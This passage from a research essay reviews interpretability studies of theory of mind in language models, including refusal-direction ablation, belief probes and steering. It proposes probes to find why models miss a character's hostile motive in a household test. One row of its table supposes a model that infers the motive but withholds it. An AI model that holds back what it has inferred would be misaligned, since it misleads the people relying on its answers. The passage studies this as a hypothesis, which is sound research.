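There is also evidence that safety training can change what models say about minds without changing how well they reason about them. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) took three small models and removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The models' ratings of how much of a mind chatbots have then rose by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings for animals rose by about 1.6. Their scores on theory of mind tests did not change significantly. If safety training hides hostile motives in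 the same way, removing this direction should make a model more likely to call Jessica a hinderer. Kim and colleagues did not report hostile motives separately, so their results do not show whether it does.

Most other research of this kind is about beliefs rather than intentions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which probes could read a story character's false belief from the activations of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and steering along the probes' directions changed the models' answers. But the representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while the representation of the true situation was fairly stable. A model with this weakness could easily lose track of what Jessica knew. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied probes for characters' beliefs to models that process video, so the method should work on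 scenes like those in the household test.

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), Chulo and Joshi used steering to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activity related to recognising emotions also rose. They attribute the improvement to emotional understanding, but steering may have raised both accuracy and this activity without one causing the other.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for the components that Qwen2.5-14B uses to handle false beliefs. They found that one group of attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, responds when a representation no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads respond to a character's outdated belief, an outdated photograph, and a variable in a computer program that keeps its old value. A second group, in later layers, then retrieves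 the answer. Steering the model with a vector derived from the photograph task changed its answers about beliefs as much as steering it with a vector derived from the belief task.

Recognising a lie requires a similar comparison, between what Jessica says and what she believes, so Qwen may already have components that could detect the mismatch. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the same heads respond to lies. Even if those heads do, the model would still have to infer why she was lying.

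### From the whistleblower to Jessica

The whistleblower scenario and the household test require different kinds of inference. Nothing in the original scenario shows whether Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, so a perfect reasoner with a charitable prior could give him a low rating. In the household test, Jessica knows the cabinet is empty and sends Kevin there anyway, so a model that infers no hostile motive has made a mistake.

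Wu and Shi found that Gemma attributed malice once the story gave a reason for it. The household scenes mention no quarrel between Jessica and Kevin, or any other reason for malice. If a model infers ill will only when given a motive, that would explain why it attributes none to Jessica. But Bauer's report was true, so their study doesn't show whether catching someone in a lie would have the same effect as a grudge.

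Politeness is also a weaker explanation in Jessica's case. Developers have good reason to train models not to accuse a whistleblower of malice lightly, but choosing "she was trying to prevent him from finding the magazine" from a list of three options is much less sensitive.

A hostile motive could also be missing from a model that has all the facts it needs to infer the motive but doesn't do so, as may have happened when GPT-4o answered without LIMP.

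Researchers could tell these cases apart by training two probes on short stories that state what a speaker knew and whether she was helping or hindering. They could then apply the probes to an open model as it answered the household questions. The table shows how to interpret the results when Jessica is hindering but the model answers that she is helping.

| Probe finds that she knew the cabinet was empty | Probe finds that she was hindering | Likely fault |
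|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model missed or lost track of a fact. |
| Yes | No | It had the fact but did not infer her motive. |
| Yes | Yes | It inferred her motive but withheld it or failed to use it. |

The last row would need a further check, because a model that overlooked the word "least" in the question would produce the same pattern. Rephrasing the question should correct that mistake but would have little effect on a model trained not to accuse people. With the correct answers, researchers could also measure how often each probe is right, which Wu and Shi could not do for Bauer's motives. Outside researchers could run this test on Gemma or Qwen, but only OpenAI could run it on GPT-5.4.
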